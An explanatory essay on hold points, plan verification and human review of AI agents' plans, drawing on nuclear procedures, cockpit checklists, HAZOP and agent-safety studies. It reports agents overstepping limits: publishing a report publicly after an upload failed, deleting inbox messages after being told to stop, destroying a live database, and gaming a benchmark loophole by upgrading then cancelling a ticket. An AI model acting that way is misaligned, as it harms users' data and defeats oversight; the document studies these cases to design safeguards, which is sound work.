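The most obvious place for a hold point is just before a step that nobody can undo. The NRC has similarly committed in its rules to take particular care when deciding on licence changes that have irreversible consequences.

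A hold also belongs before a step that hides the evidence a reviewer needs to check earlier work. An inspector can look at the steel bars in a concrete wall only before the concrete is poured. Deleting the old orders is irreversible, and it also removes the originals that a reviewer would compare with the copy.

The third place for a hold is where authority passes from one group to another. Developers who own a test server may be free to let an agent experiment on it, but they can't approve changes to the live shop. A hold before those changes makes the agent get consent from whoever runs the shop. Mechanics and pilots have a similar handover, and a signature at that point might have helped the crew in Chicago whose engine levers had moved.

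The writer should also consider how long the system can safely wait at a hold point. If the agent pauses new orders before the copy and resumes them after the switch, a hold between those steps would keep the shop closed until someone replied. Once orders resume, the shop is open and both servers still have the old orders, so the agent could wait a month without much harm.

### What a hold has to state

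A hold needs to specify what stops, who can release it, on what evidence, what happens if that person refuses, and how the system stays safe in the meantime. For the server plan, it might read:

> 6. HOLD: do not delete or change anything on shop-old-1.
>
> Released by: the head of accounts, or the finance director if the head of accounts is away.
>
> Evidence: the saved results of the copy check, and a list of every program that has read shop-old-1 in the past seven days.
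>
> IF the releaser refuses OR does not reply, THEN keep the old orders and report to the database manager.
>
> While waiting: the shop runs on shop-new-1, and shop-old-1 stays switched on.

The list of programs would show that the accounting program still reads from the old server. The release covers only the plan that the head of accounts saw, so a changed plan needs a new release. If the release comes several days after the agent collected the evidence, the agent should collect it again before deleting anything.

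Refusals need care because agents are built to look for another path after one, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. The hold above therefore forbids any deletion or change on the old server, not just one particular command.

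A written hold does nothing if the agent ignores it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing human checkpoints into an application's specification and having separate software enforce it, so that the checkpoints don't depend on the agent's self-restraint. In the shop's case, the agent could have no password for the deletion until the head of accounts releases the hold.

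### Hold calls in the cockpit

Pilots use the word "hold" more loosely, for a stop they choose themselves when something interrupts a checklist. Degani and Wiener found that pilots rarely call a hold, even where their airline requires it.

Linde and Goguen, in *Checklist Interruption and Resumption*, analysed what 14 crews said during a simulated Boeing 707 flight. Better crews were more likely to use explicit holds. The length of interruptions was also related to crew quality, though better crews did not have fewer of them. The study can't show that the holds themselves made a difference, because it covered so few crews and good crews probably do many things well.

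Neither study establishes why pilots left out the call. One likely reason is that they have to remember it just when something else needs their attention, and nothing happens if they forget. Crews also learned to finish a checklist before answering the radio, so calling "hold" could have felt like announcing that they were breaking the rule. Some airlines had no procedure for interruptions.

Linde and Goguen also suggest that a hold call could backfire because, although it gives the crew less to remember, each pilot may assume that another will restart the list. Airline procedures did not say whose job that was. An AI plan can avoid both problems if software stops the agent automatically and reminds one named person that the agent is waiting.

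### How people respond to agents' requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of these requests, and the company's later announcement gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them.

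Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual requests. People evidently object when they see a whole plan, but they may do so because the plan is clumsy or doesn't address what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how many hazards they notice.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

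Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people at work may be more careful. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may also come from differences between testers, if those who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

Other studies describe the same problem outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. The reports only cover failures, so they don't show how often approval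 works.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Unlike a nuclear inspector, who is supposed to be independent of the schedule, the person approving an agent's request is usually waiting for the agent to finish.

### An experiment with fewer requests

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Yan had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

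| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An AI model, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's rules, then the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

If fatigue were the main problem, the second group, which had fewer requests, should have blocked more unrequested actions. It saw all seven and spent about 12 seconds per request, compared with 8 in the first group, but blocked slightly fewer of them. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

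The third group mostly postponed its decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, these users approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan doesn't explain the difference, but some of it may come from recruitment, because Yan added people to the third group later, without random assignment.

Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake, since many of the seven actions were mild. In the first group, 88% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the call, while 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

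### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold is worth the delay if:

(chance of a serious error) × (chance that the reviewer catches it) × (harm avoided) > cost of the hold

Suppose, for illustration, that deleting the old orders has a 1 in 200 chance of being a serious error that would cost the company $200,000, and that the hold costs $120 in delay and the reviewer's time. If the reviewer catches half of such errors, the hold saves 0.005 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $500 on average, well above its cost. It breaks even if the reviewer catches 12%. Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in a session, which would save $170, but only 5% after 50 requests, which would save $50, less than the hold costs.

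For a step that puts only $200 at risk, even a perfect reviewer would save an average of $1. Holds at such steps can also make the important ones less effective. In a hypothetical plan with 60 steps, each has the same 1 in 200 chance of an error. The first 55 each put $200 at risk, and the last five each put $200,000 at risk. With holds at only the last five, a reviewer who catches 17% of errors saves $850 on average. With holds at all 60, the reviewer reaches the important steps after 55 requests and catches only 5% of the errors there, which saves $250. The other 55 holds add less than $10. The extra holds cut the benefit by more than two-thirds, before counting the cost of the reviewer's time.

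A quick human approval also saves less when it follows an automatic check. In Anthropic's test, the human testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed. At that rate, adding the approval would save about $6 at the deletion step (0.005 × 6/1,053 × $200,000). But those testers were clicking through requests, whereas a head of accounts would have the evidence and time to read it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier test, its automatic check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

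### Few holds or many

The calculation supports having few holds, and several proposals aim for that. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. It blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends only the rest to a person. Another approach is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its mistakes can't spread. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this reduced Claude Code's requests for approval by 84%. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that each approval requires the user to keep track of the whole plan and foresee the consequences of the next step. They want developers to slow users down at strategic points,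 and employers to rotate reviewers before their attention fades.

The argument for many holds is that nobody knows in advance which steps are dangerous. If holds depend on classifying actions first, a dangerous step that looks harmless may not get one. Yan built a program that uses an AI model to sort tools by their consequences. In a simulation of rules that ban one kind of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the banned kind. Two steps that each look harmless can also combine to destroy the only backup. In Yan's experiment, the group that had to approve every action blocked the most.

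Nuclear plants can use more holds because they have staff whose job is inspection. An agent's user has other work to do, and may see hundreds of requests a day. For most AI plans, a few holds with good evidence seem better, with routine steps left to automatic checks and a sandbox. People can still watch the agent between holds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often.

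A company can measure its own reviewers' chance of catching an error, which is the most important number in the calculation. It can occasionally show reviewers a dangerous command in place of the real request, as Anthropic did, without running that command. If reviewers catch errors at a rate below break-even, the company needs to give them better evidence or fewer requests.

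## Testing a procedure before it is used

Verification steps and hold points catch problems while work is under way. That may be too late in an emergency, so nuclear plants test their emergency operating procedures (EOPs) before operators need them.

### Six objectives

Plants call this testing "verification and validation", but in the early 1980s they disagreed about which word meant what. The NRC let each plant define the terms and specified only the results it wanted. Its 1982 guidelines for emergency procedures set six objectives and describe several methods of testing. In a desk review, someone compares the procedure with the technical documents it is based on. In a walk-through, operators go through the procedure step by step at the real control panels without operating anything. In a simulator exercise, they carry it out in a replica control room while a computer simulates the plant's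 response. Engineers can also calculate by computer whether the planned actions would, for example, keep the reactor core covered with water.

The NRC's 1985 instructions to its reviewers match testing methods to six objectives. The table leaves out group discussions among operators and other staff because they count towards all six.

| Objective | Methods the NRC expects |
|---|---|
| Technically correct: the procedure agrees with the technical guidelines | Desk review, computer analysis |
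| Correctly written: it follows the writer's guide | Desk review |
| Usable: operators can follow it without confusion, delays or errors | Walk-through, simulator |
| Matches the plant: the controls and instruments exist, with the same names and units | Walk-through, or a simulator specific to that plant |
| Suits the crew: the smallest crew allowed can understand it with their training | Desk review, walk-through, simulator |
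| Will work: it guides operators in limiting the effects of an accident | Desk review, walk-through, simulator |

According to the 1982 guidelines, only a walk-through can adequately check that a procedure's text matches the plant, and the evidence that the procedure will work should include simulation. The 1985 instructions also accept a plant-specific simulator for checking the text against the plant, but they don't list desk review for this purpose. Someone comparing two documents at a desk can't discover that both give the wrong name for a switch.

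The NRC warns that even a simulator modelled on the plant can't exercise every part of the emergency operating procedures, so the plant has to explain how it will test the rest. The test scenarios should include several failures, both at once and one after another. If a site has more than one reactor, operators should repeat the walk-through at each one to the extent that the reactors differ.

At the Idaho test reactor, Ostrom and colleagues tested the procedures mainly through simulator scenarios and walk-throughs. They used the results to revise their writer's guide as well as the procedures, since a fault in the guide can turn up in every procedure that follows it.

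### What inspectors found at real plants

The NRC first inspected how well plants were following the methods they had promised to use. In early 1988, it suspended that work and sent inspectors to find out whether the EOPs themselves were technically adequate and usable. They visited 29 plants according to Ostrom and colleagues, or 28 according to the NRC. In 1989, ten years after Three Mile Island, the NRC reported that there were still numerous problems. Some plants had produced the writer's guide after the procedures it was meant to govern. Some had tested their procedures incorrectly, and others had not tested them.

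An inspection at Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska in the summer of 1988 gives an idea of the faults involved. The NRC's team walked through all the EOPs and the supporting procedures they referred to. Among other things, the inspectors found that:

- One step required a water level of at least five feet six inches, but the gauges read only in feet.
- Operators had to pump a tank down to its "low level mark", which two operators could not find.
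- A caution gave limits for a pump's pressure and motor current, but the control room displayed neither. After damage to the core, radiation would probably keep people away from the gauges beside the pump.
- One step put a switch in "manual override", and a later step put it in "manual" again, although nobody had moved it in between. The names also differed from those on the panel, and the senior operator with the team could not work out what to do.
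- Operators had to add 275 pounds each of boric acid and borax to the reactor's water, but had no method for weighing them.

A careful reader at a desk might have caught the last two, but the others depend on facts about the gauges, the tank and the building. The plant had noticed the weighing problem in its own tests in 1984 and responded by stating that someone would develop a procedure, but there was still none four years later.

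A set of procedures can have such faults and still be usable. In the spring of 1988, NRC inspectors found numerous deficiencies in the EOPs at Crystal River in Florida, but judged the procedures adequate for the plant to keep operating.

In an information notice, the NRC (1992) described further inspections from October 1988 to September 1991. Some plants had dealt with the earlier criticisms, but most inspections still raised technical concerns. Inadequate testing was again among the weaknesses. Some procedures called for actions that would be impossible under accident conditions, or for equipment that operators couldn't reach. The notice doesn't give the number of plants with each fault, so it is hard to tell how common the worst faults were.

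### Six checks on an AI plan

Someone who approves an AI plan by reading it is doing a desk review. Under the NRC's scheme, a desk review contributes to four of the six objectives but is not enough by itself to meet any of them. A good format doesn't change this, because a precisely written plan can still name a server that the company switched off last week.

Each objective has a possible counterpart for the plan to move the shop's orders:

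| Objective | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Technically correct | Compare the steps with the company's rules for handling customer data |
| Correctly written | Have a program look for unapproved verbs, steps with two actions and an IF without a THEN |
| Usable | Have the agent carry out the plan several times in a sandbox, and look for skipped or repeated steps |
| Matches the plant | Query the live servers to confirm that every server, database and permission in the plan exists |
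| Suits the crew | Test with the same AI model, tools and permissions as in the real job, and confirm that someone will be available to release each hold |
| Will work | Run the plan on a copy of the shop, then again with faults such as a full disk or a copy that stops halfway |

Many software tools also offer a dry run, in which they report what a command would change without changing it. This is close to a walk-through, because the command has to find the real servers and files. A dry run of the deletion might list a folder of old invoices that nobody had mentioned. But since nothing changes, later steps can't use the results of earlier ones. In a dry run of the whole plan, the new server would still be empty when the agent reached the step of switching to it.

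In a sandbox the steps do build on each other, but the sandbox is only a copy. If it leaves out the accounting program that reads the old server every night, the test will succeed and the real deletion will still break the accounts. Even if the sandbox includes that program, the test will miss the problem if it ends before the program runs. As with a simulator, the reviewer needs to know what the test couldn't cover.

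One successful run is also weak evidence, because an agent may do the same job differently next time. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models in a simulated cockpit on 73 emergency tasks across two types of light aircraft. Each model attempted each task three times. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal and never broke a safety rule, even briefly. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, but succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of the tasks. Models sometimes left out steps that they carried out in other runs of the same task.

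If GPT-5.6 Sol had had the same 72.6% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded three times in a row on about 38% of them. The actual figure was higher, which suggests that it was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, so a few repeats can help show whether a plan is reliable. The models relied on their own knowledge of flying, without the aircraft's written procedures, and might be more consistent with a plan to follow. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model met all the critical goals but missed others. A test of only the main result would have passed those runs.

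Most AI plans don't warrant all six checks. An early guide for NRC inspectors rated each checklist item by its probable effect on operators' performance, so that inspectors with limited time could choose the most important ones. The format check and the queries to live servers take seconds and could be run on every AI plan. The sandbox runs make more sense for plans with irreversible steps.

### Model checking

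Model checking covers every run that a simplified model allows, while a sandbox test covers only the runs that somebody tries. To check an operator procedure, an engineer describes the equipment and how it can fail, the steps of the procedure, and what the operators might do, such as skip a step. A program works out every state that this model can reach and looks for forbidden ones. If it finds one, it prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of events that leads to that state.

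For example, in the plan with three steps (copy, switch, delete), the engineer could forbid any state in which neither server holds all the orders. If the copy can either succeed or stop halfway, there are seven possible states, one at the start and two after each step. In one of these, the copy has stopped halfway and the agent has deleted the originals, so the program prints "copy stops halfway, switch, delete". If the engineer adds a check that stops the agent when the servers differ, no sequence leads to the forbidden state. But if the model also allows the agent to skip the check, the program finds a counterexample again. The safety of the plan therefore depends on something that makes the agent do the check.

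Models quickly become difficult to search as they grow. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 20 facts can produce about a million (2²⁰) states at each step of the plan. Bounded model checking examines only sequences up to a chosen length, so it can miss a hazard that takes longer to develop.

### Checks before, during and after the work

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* classifies methods by whether they check an agent's actions before execution, at run time or afterwards. A check before execution can cover the whole plan, but it relies on a model of the world. A check at run time can use actual results, but it usually covers only one action or a short series. A check afterwards can use the complete record, which is too late to prevent harm in the real job but useful for scoring a test in a sandbox.

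According to the survey, run-time checking is the most mature approach to enforcing safety rules. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But an agent may have no good alternative once software blocks its action. In another study, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and notes that the finding comes from a single study.

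### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce that tax by proving a plan correct before using it to guide the agent when software blocks an action. One test setting is airline customer service, where the agent can look up, change and cancel reservations.

The work begins with two sorts of specification. A tool contract gives the precondition of a tool and what its result must satisfy. A policy specification is a rule about a sequence of calls, such as "check that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights before cancelling". In symbols, this is:

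∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, for every call c that cancels a reservation, an earlier call c′ must have checked the same reservation and found no flown flights. (The symbol ≺ means "came before".) A language model drafts the specifications from the airline's policy. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add whatever is missing. This took a few hours for each of three settings and produced 98 specifications in total.

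For each request, a language model writes a plan as a set of states connected by actions and conditions. In the researchers' example, a faulty plan is to look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, cancel if it was within 24 hours, and otherwise refuse. The plan has no step for checking whether the customer has already flown.

Before the agent uses any tool, Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, an automatic prover, which tries to prove three properties:

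1. **Every call meets its tool's precondition.** If Σ stands for everything known at that point, g for the condition on the branch and P for the precondition, Dafny must prove that Σ ∧ g ⇒ P.
2. **The plan can't get stuck.** At every branch, at least one condition must be true. "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the second were "more than 25 hours", the agent would have no next step for a booking made exactly 25 hours ago.
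3. **Every path obeys the policy.** Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls along the way and tests each specification against it wherever the plan can end.

The faulty plan fails the third test because the log for one path contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. Soteria sends the planner a description of the fault and lets it try again, up to eight times. Plans may not contain loops. Where branches rejoin, the prover carries forward the statement that one set of facts or the other is true, so it doesn't have to list the paths one by one.

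Soteria also has a library of proved sub-plans that the planner can combine for standard jobs such as cancellations. On the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If no version of a plan passes, Soteria uses the best partly proved one and warns the agent about the unproved parts.

At run time, a monitor checks each proposed call against the specifications and the real log, and blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent then sees the remaining steps of the plan and can choose another action. If a tool returns a result that violates its contract, Soteria stops the job, because the proof relied on that contract. Soteria's normal mode lets the agent depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule, while a strict mode allows only the actions in the plan.

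The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models, all now well behind the best models. They compared it with four alternatives: no safeguards, an AI judge and two rule-based monitors. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
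| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

With Soteria, no agent broke a rule on any task. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers scored the agents on the same rules that the monitor enforces. The result is more informative for rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, because blocking calls can't make an agent take that action.

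The gains in completed tasks are more informative, but some are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and one of the rule-based monitors averaged 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules also reduced completion of the file tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of them under Soteria, compared with 30.2% without safeguards if rule-breaking is ignored.

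For someone approving a plan, the most important result may be that the proof alone reduced violations only slightly. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with an unproved plan, 10 times after Soteria added the proof, 12 times with sub-plans as well, and zero times with the monitor. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 27, 24, 22 and zero. Nearly all the plans passed when sub-plans were available, so most of the remaining violations probably came from agents that departed from a sound plan.

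The monitor adds almost no delay, but planning costs money. With Opus 4.6, the average airline task cost $0.80 under Soteria and $0.32 without safeguards, because Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message. The file tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria reduced their cost from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Checks derived from manuals

People have to check Soteria's specifications. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates more of that work. It turns a manual and a list of tools into test tasks, with checks on the record of what an agent did. For example, a company's manual has rules for when staff should take equipment from the warehouse and when they should order it. In one task, the requested computer screen is in stock, so the checks forbid any purchase order and require the agent to look at the inventory before assigning someone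 to fetch the screen.

A language model writes these checks and might misread the manual, so MANTRA has a model separately write a "world model", a description of which actions the manual allows in each state and what they change. A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, then uses bounded model checking to find sequences of calls on which the two disagree. If a sequence passes all the checks but violates the world model, this suggests that the checks are too weak or the world model too strict. If the world model allows a sequence that fails any check, this suggests that the checks are too strict or the world model too loose. MANTRA uses these disagreements to repair both, and a person steps in only if that fails. This process produced 285 tasks in six fields, some from manuals of more than 50 pages.

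MANTRA tests agents after they have acted, but software could apply similar checks to the steps of a plan before anyone approves it. Anand and colleagues don't assume that the world model is correct. Agreement between it and the checks doesn't prove that either is right, because a language model may misread an ambiguous manual the same way twice.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a plan obeys the written rules in the model, but the model can be wrong about the equipment. Suppose an engineer had modelled Three Mile Island and assumed that the valve's indicator light always showed the valve's actual position. The model would have contained no state in which the light indicated "closed" while the valve was open, so a model checker would have found no fault in a procedure that relied on the light.

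Soteria's run-time checks can catch errors of this kind only if the tool's result reveals them. If the contract for a copying tool requires only that it return "done", a tool that returns "done" after copying half the orders satisfies the contract. The plan therefore still needs to be compared with the live servers after the proof, just as a procedure still needs a walk-through after a desk review.

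The rules can be wrong too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. He et al. checked their specifications by hand but still found some wrong or missing when they audited the results.

Even a correct translation can leave a loophole. A business-class ticket is one of the grounds on which the airline allows customers to cancel. In one test without safeguards, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, and the benchmark gave it full credit because the cancellation was the expected outcome. Soteria's monitor would have stopped that run because the agent never checked whether any flights had already been flown. But the formal rules for changing and cancelling reservations don't seem to stop an agent that upgrades the ticket, looks up the reservation again, checks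 for flights already flown and then cancels. Dafny could prove that such a plan complies. To close the loophole, someone would have to notice that the rule should refer to the ticket the customer held when asking to cancel.

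## One AI plan reviewed in two formats

Most people who approve an agent's plan have no prover and no copy of the company's systems to test it on, so they can only read the text and ask whatever questions they think of. Chemical engineers have a standard set of questions for reviewing procedures, and the same questions suit an AI plan. In the example below, an agent is to move an online shop's customer database to a new server and delete the old copy. The shop and its details are fictional, but several of the hazards have caused real data losses.

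### How chemical plants review a procedure

The British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) traces the method to two questions about each step of a procedure, which are what happens if the operator skips it and what happens if the operator does it wrong. To be more thorough, ICI split these questions into guide words such as "more", "less" and "out of sequence".

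The review team first agrees on the starting conditions and splits any step that contains several actions. For each guide word, it then notes the possible causes, the consequences and whatever would prevent them. The aim is to find out what would happen if somebody didn't follow the procedure, rather than whether the procedure is correct.

The questions can still reveal faults in the writing. In one example from Bridges and Clark, operators who have lost cooling water must "block in" the feed to two reactors. The team realised that an operator might leave a control valve open because the writer had not used the word "close". It also noticed that the next step, shutting down the feed pump, should come first, because closing the valves against a running pump could damage a seal and start a fire. Experienced operators already shut down the pump first, but an agent that followed the text literally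 would block in the feed first.

At one chemical complex with more than 3,000 relief valves, engineers resized about 3% of them to guard against possible accidents they found only by analysing startup and other non-routine work. This example comes from two authors who work for a firm that teaches this kind of review, and they report no controlled comparison with other methods. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the step-by-step version of this review as very repetitive but necessary for completeness, and notes that someone must first write procedural descriptions.

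### Six lines and twelve steps

Suppose the agent presents this plan:

> 1. Get everything ready.
> 2. Back up the data.
> 3. Copy it all across.
> 4. Switch traffic over.
> 5. Make sure it works.
> 6. Clean up.

Real plans can be about as short. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes his four-line plan for moving a website with Claude Code in February 2026. The plan didn't include deleting anything or mention that the site would share its set-up with an unrelated course platform. While removing duplicates, the agent deleted the platform's live database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

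As a procedure, the shop's plan might look like this:

> **Move database "customers" from db-old-1 to db-new-1**
>
> Preconditions:
> - Database "customers" on db-old-1 is smaller than 80 GB.
> - db-new-1 has at least 200 GB free and no database named "customers".
> - The shop manager has agreed to a pause in account changes from 02:00 to 04:00 on Sunday.
>
> IF the agent cannot complete a step, THEN stop and report to the database manager. IF this happens in steps 1 to 7, THEN also resume account changes in shop-web.
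>
> 1. Pause account changes, including new accounts, in the program shop-web.
> 2. Save a backup of "customers" from db-old-1 to a new file, customers-0614, on the storage server vault-1.
> 3. Restore customers-0614 to the server test-1.
> 4. Verify the backup. Evidence: the record counts that the checking program reads from db-old-1 and test-1. Expected: equal counts of at least 312,000. IF the counts are not as expected OR the program cannot read them, THEN stop as above.
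> 5. Copy "customers" from db-old-1 to db-new-1.
> 6. Verify the copy. Evidence: the record counts from db-old-1 and db-new-1. Expected: equal counts of at least 312,000. IF the counts are as expected, THEN go to step 8.
> 7. Delete the failed copy of "customers" from db-new-1. IF this is the first failure, THEN go to step 5. IF this is the second failure, THEN stop as above.
> 8. Switch shop-web from db-old-1 to db-new-1.
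> 9. Resume account changes in shop-web.
> 10. Wait seven days.
> 11. HOLD: do not delete or change anything on db-old-1. Released by: the database manager. Evidence: the saved results of steps 4 and 6. IF the manager refuses OR does not reply, THEN keep the database.
> 12. Delete "customers" from db-old-1.

This plan looks careful and follows most of the rules for wording steps, branches, checks and holds, but it contains several serious hazards.

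### Seventy-two questions

The reviewer applies six guide words to each step: omitted, too early, too late, wrong object, too much and repeated. All but "repeated" correspond closely to words on the chemical industry's lists. Software can easily run the same command twice, so it is worth adding. Twelve steps and six guide words make 72 questions. Here is one for each guide word:

| Question | What would happen | What would catch it |
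|---|---|---|
| Step 8 omitted | The shop keeps using db-old-1, and step 12 deletes its live data | Nothing in the plan |
| Step 12 too early, before the week is over | A problem with the new server comes to light after the original has gone | The hold |
| Step 6 too late, after step 9 | New customers make the counts differ, so step 7 deletes the live database from db-new-1 | Nothing in the plan |
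| Step 7 on the wrong object | The agent deletes the original from db-old-1 | Nothing in the plan, though the backup could replace it |
| Step 12 does too much | The agent deletes other databases along with "customers" | Depends on what else db-old-1 holds |
| Step 1 repeated | One "resume" command may not undo two pauses | Depends on how shop-web handles pauses |

The reviewer needs facts from outside the plan for the last two. Haugen and Rausand treat this as a normal outcome of a review in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*. One question in their flowchart is whether there are any hazards, and the answer "not sure" leads to a box marked "Need more information".

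The grid below covers all 72 questions. A tick means the reviewer can work out the consequences from the plan, even if they are bad. A question mark means the reviewer needs other information, and a dash means the question makes little sense for that step.

| Step | Omitted | Too early | Too late | Wrong object | Too much | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause changes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ? | ? |
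| 2. Save backup | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ? |
| 3. Restore backup | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ? | ✓ |
| 4. Verify backup | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | – | ✓ |
| 5. Copy database | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ? | ✓ |
| 6. Verify copy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | – | ✓ |
| 7. Delete failed copy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| 8. Switch shop-web | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| 9. Resume changes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ? | ✓ |
| 10. Wait | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ? | – |
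| 11. Hold | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ |
| 12. Delete original | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ |

The same guide words give 36 questions for the six-line plan. The reviewer knows what the job is for, so they can assume "clean up" includes deleting the old copy.

| | Six-line plan | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer can answer from the plan | 13 | 46 |
| Reviewer needs other information | 11 | 21 |
| Reviewer cannot ask the question | 12 | 0 |
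| Question makes little sense | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 72 |

The six-line plan does fairly well on omissions and timing, which account for all 13 of its answers. Its lines come in a definite order, so anyone can see that switching traffic before copying the data would be a mistake. But the reviewer can't apply "wrong object" or "too much" to any line, because none names an object or sets a limit. If the agent is supposed to copy "it all", for example, no amount counts as too much. Haugen and Rausand also list "unclear" as a guide word, which would apply to every line.

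The procedure lets the reviewer ask those questions, but usually doesn't contain the answers. Of its 24 questions about whether a step acts on the wrong object or does too much, the reviewer can answer only five from the plan, while 16 need other information. Someone else might mark a few of the squares differently, and one invented example can't show how well real reviewers would do. The pattern is plausible, though, because a plan gives the order of its steps but only the names of the things they act on.

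### Exact names for the wrong things

A reviewer can easily read an exact name without checking what it refers to. In 2022, the software company Atlassian wanted to remove an old app from its customers' sites, the online workspaces that hold their data. According to Atlassian (2022), one team gave another the identification numbers of entire sites instead of those of the app. The deletion tool accepted either kind and gave no warning. Reviewers had checked which command the deletion script used and how, but not what the numbers referred to.

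Testing did not reveal the mistake either. The numbers did not exist in the company's test system, so a trial there could not show what they referred to. A first run on 30 real sites went well because its numbers dated from before the misunderstanding. The next run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes, and some customers waited up to 14 days to get theirs back.

Some commands don't name what they act on. Grigorev's agent used "terraform destroy", which deletes everything that a separate file lists as part of the set-up. When Grigorev transferred this file from his old computer to help the agent identify duplicates, the agent replaced its own file with it. The old file listed the live course platform. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. The step "Run terraform destroy" would look exact in a plan, but a reviewer would need the file to know what the command would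 delete.

A query of the live servers could confirm that each name exists and show the reviewer what it refers to. For step 12, the query might show that db-old-1 also holds the shop's gift-card balances, which would be far more useful than a warning that deletion is permanent.

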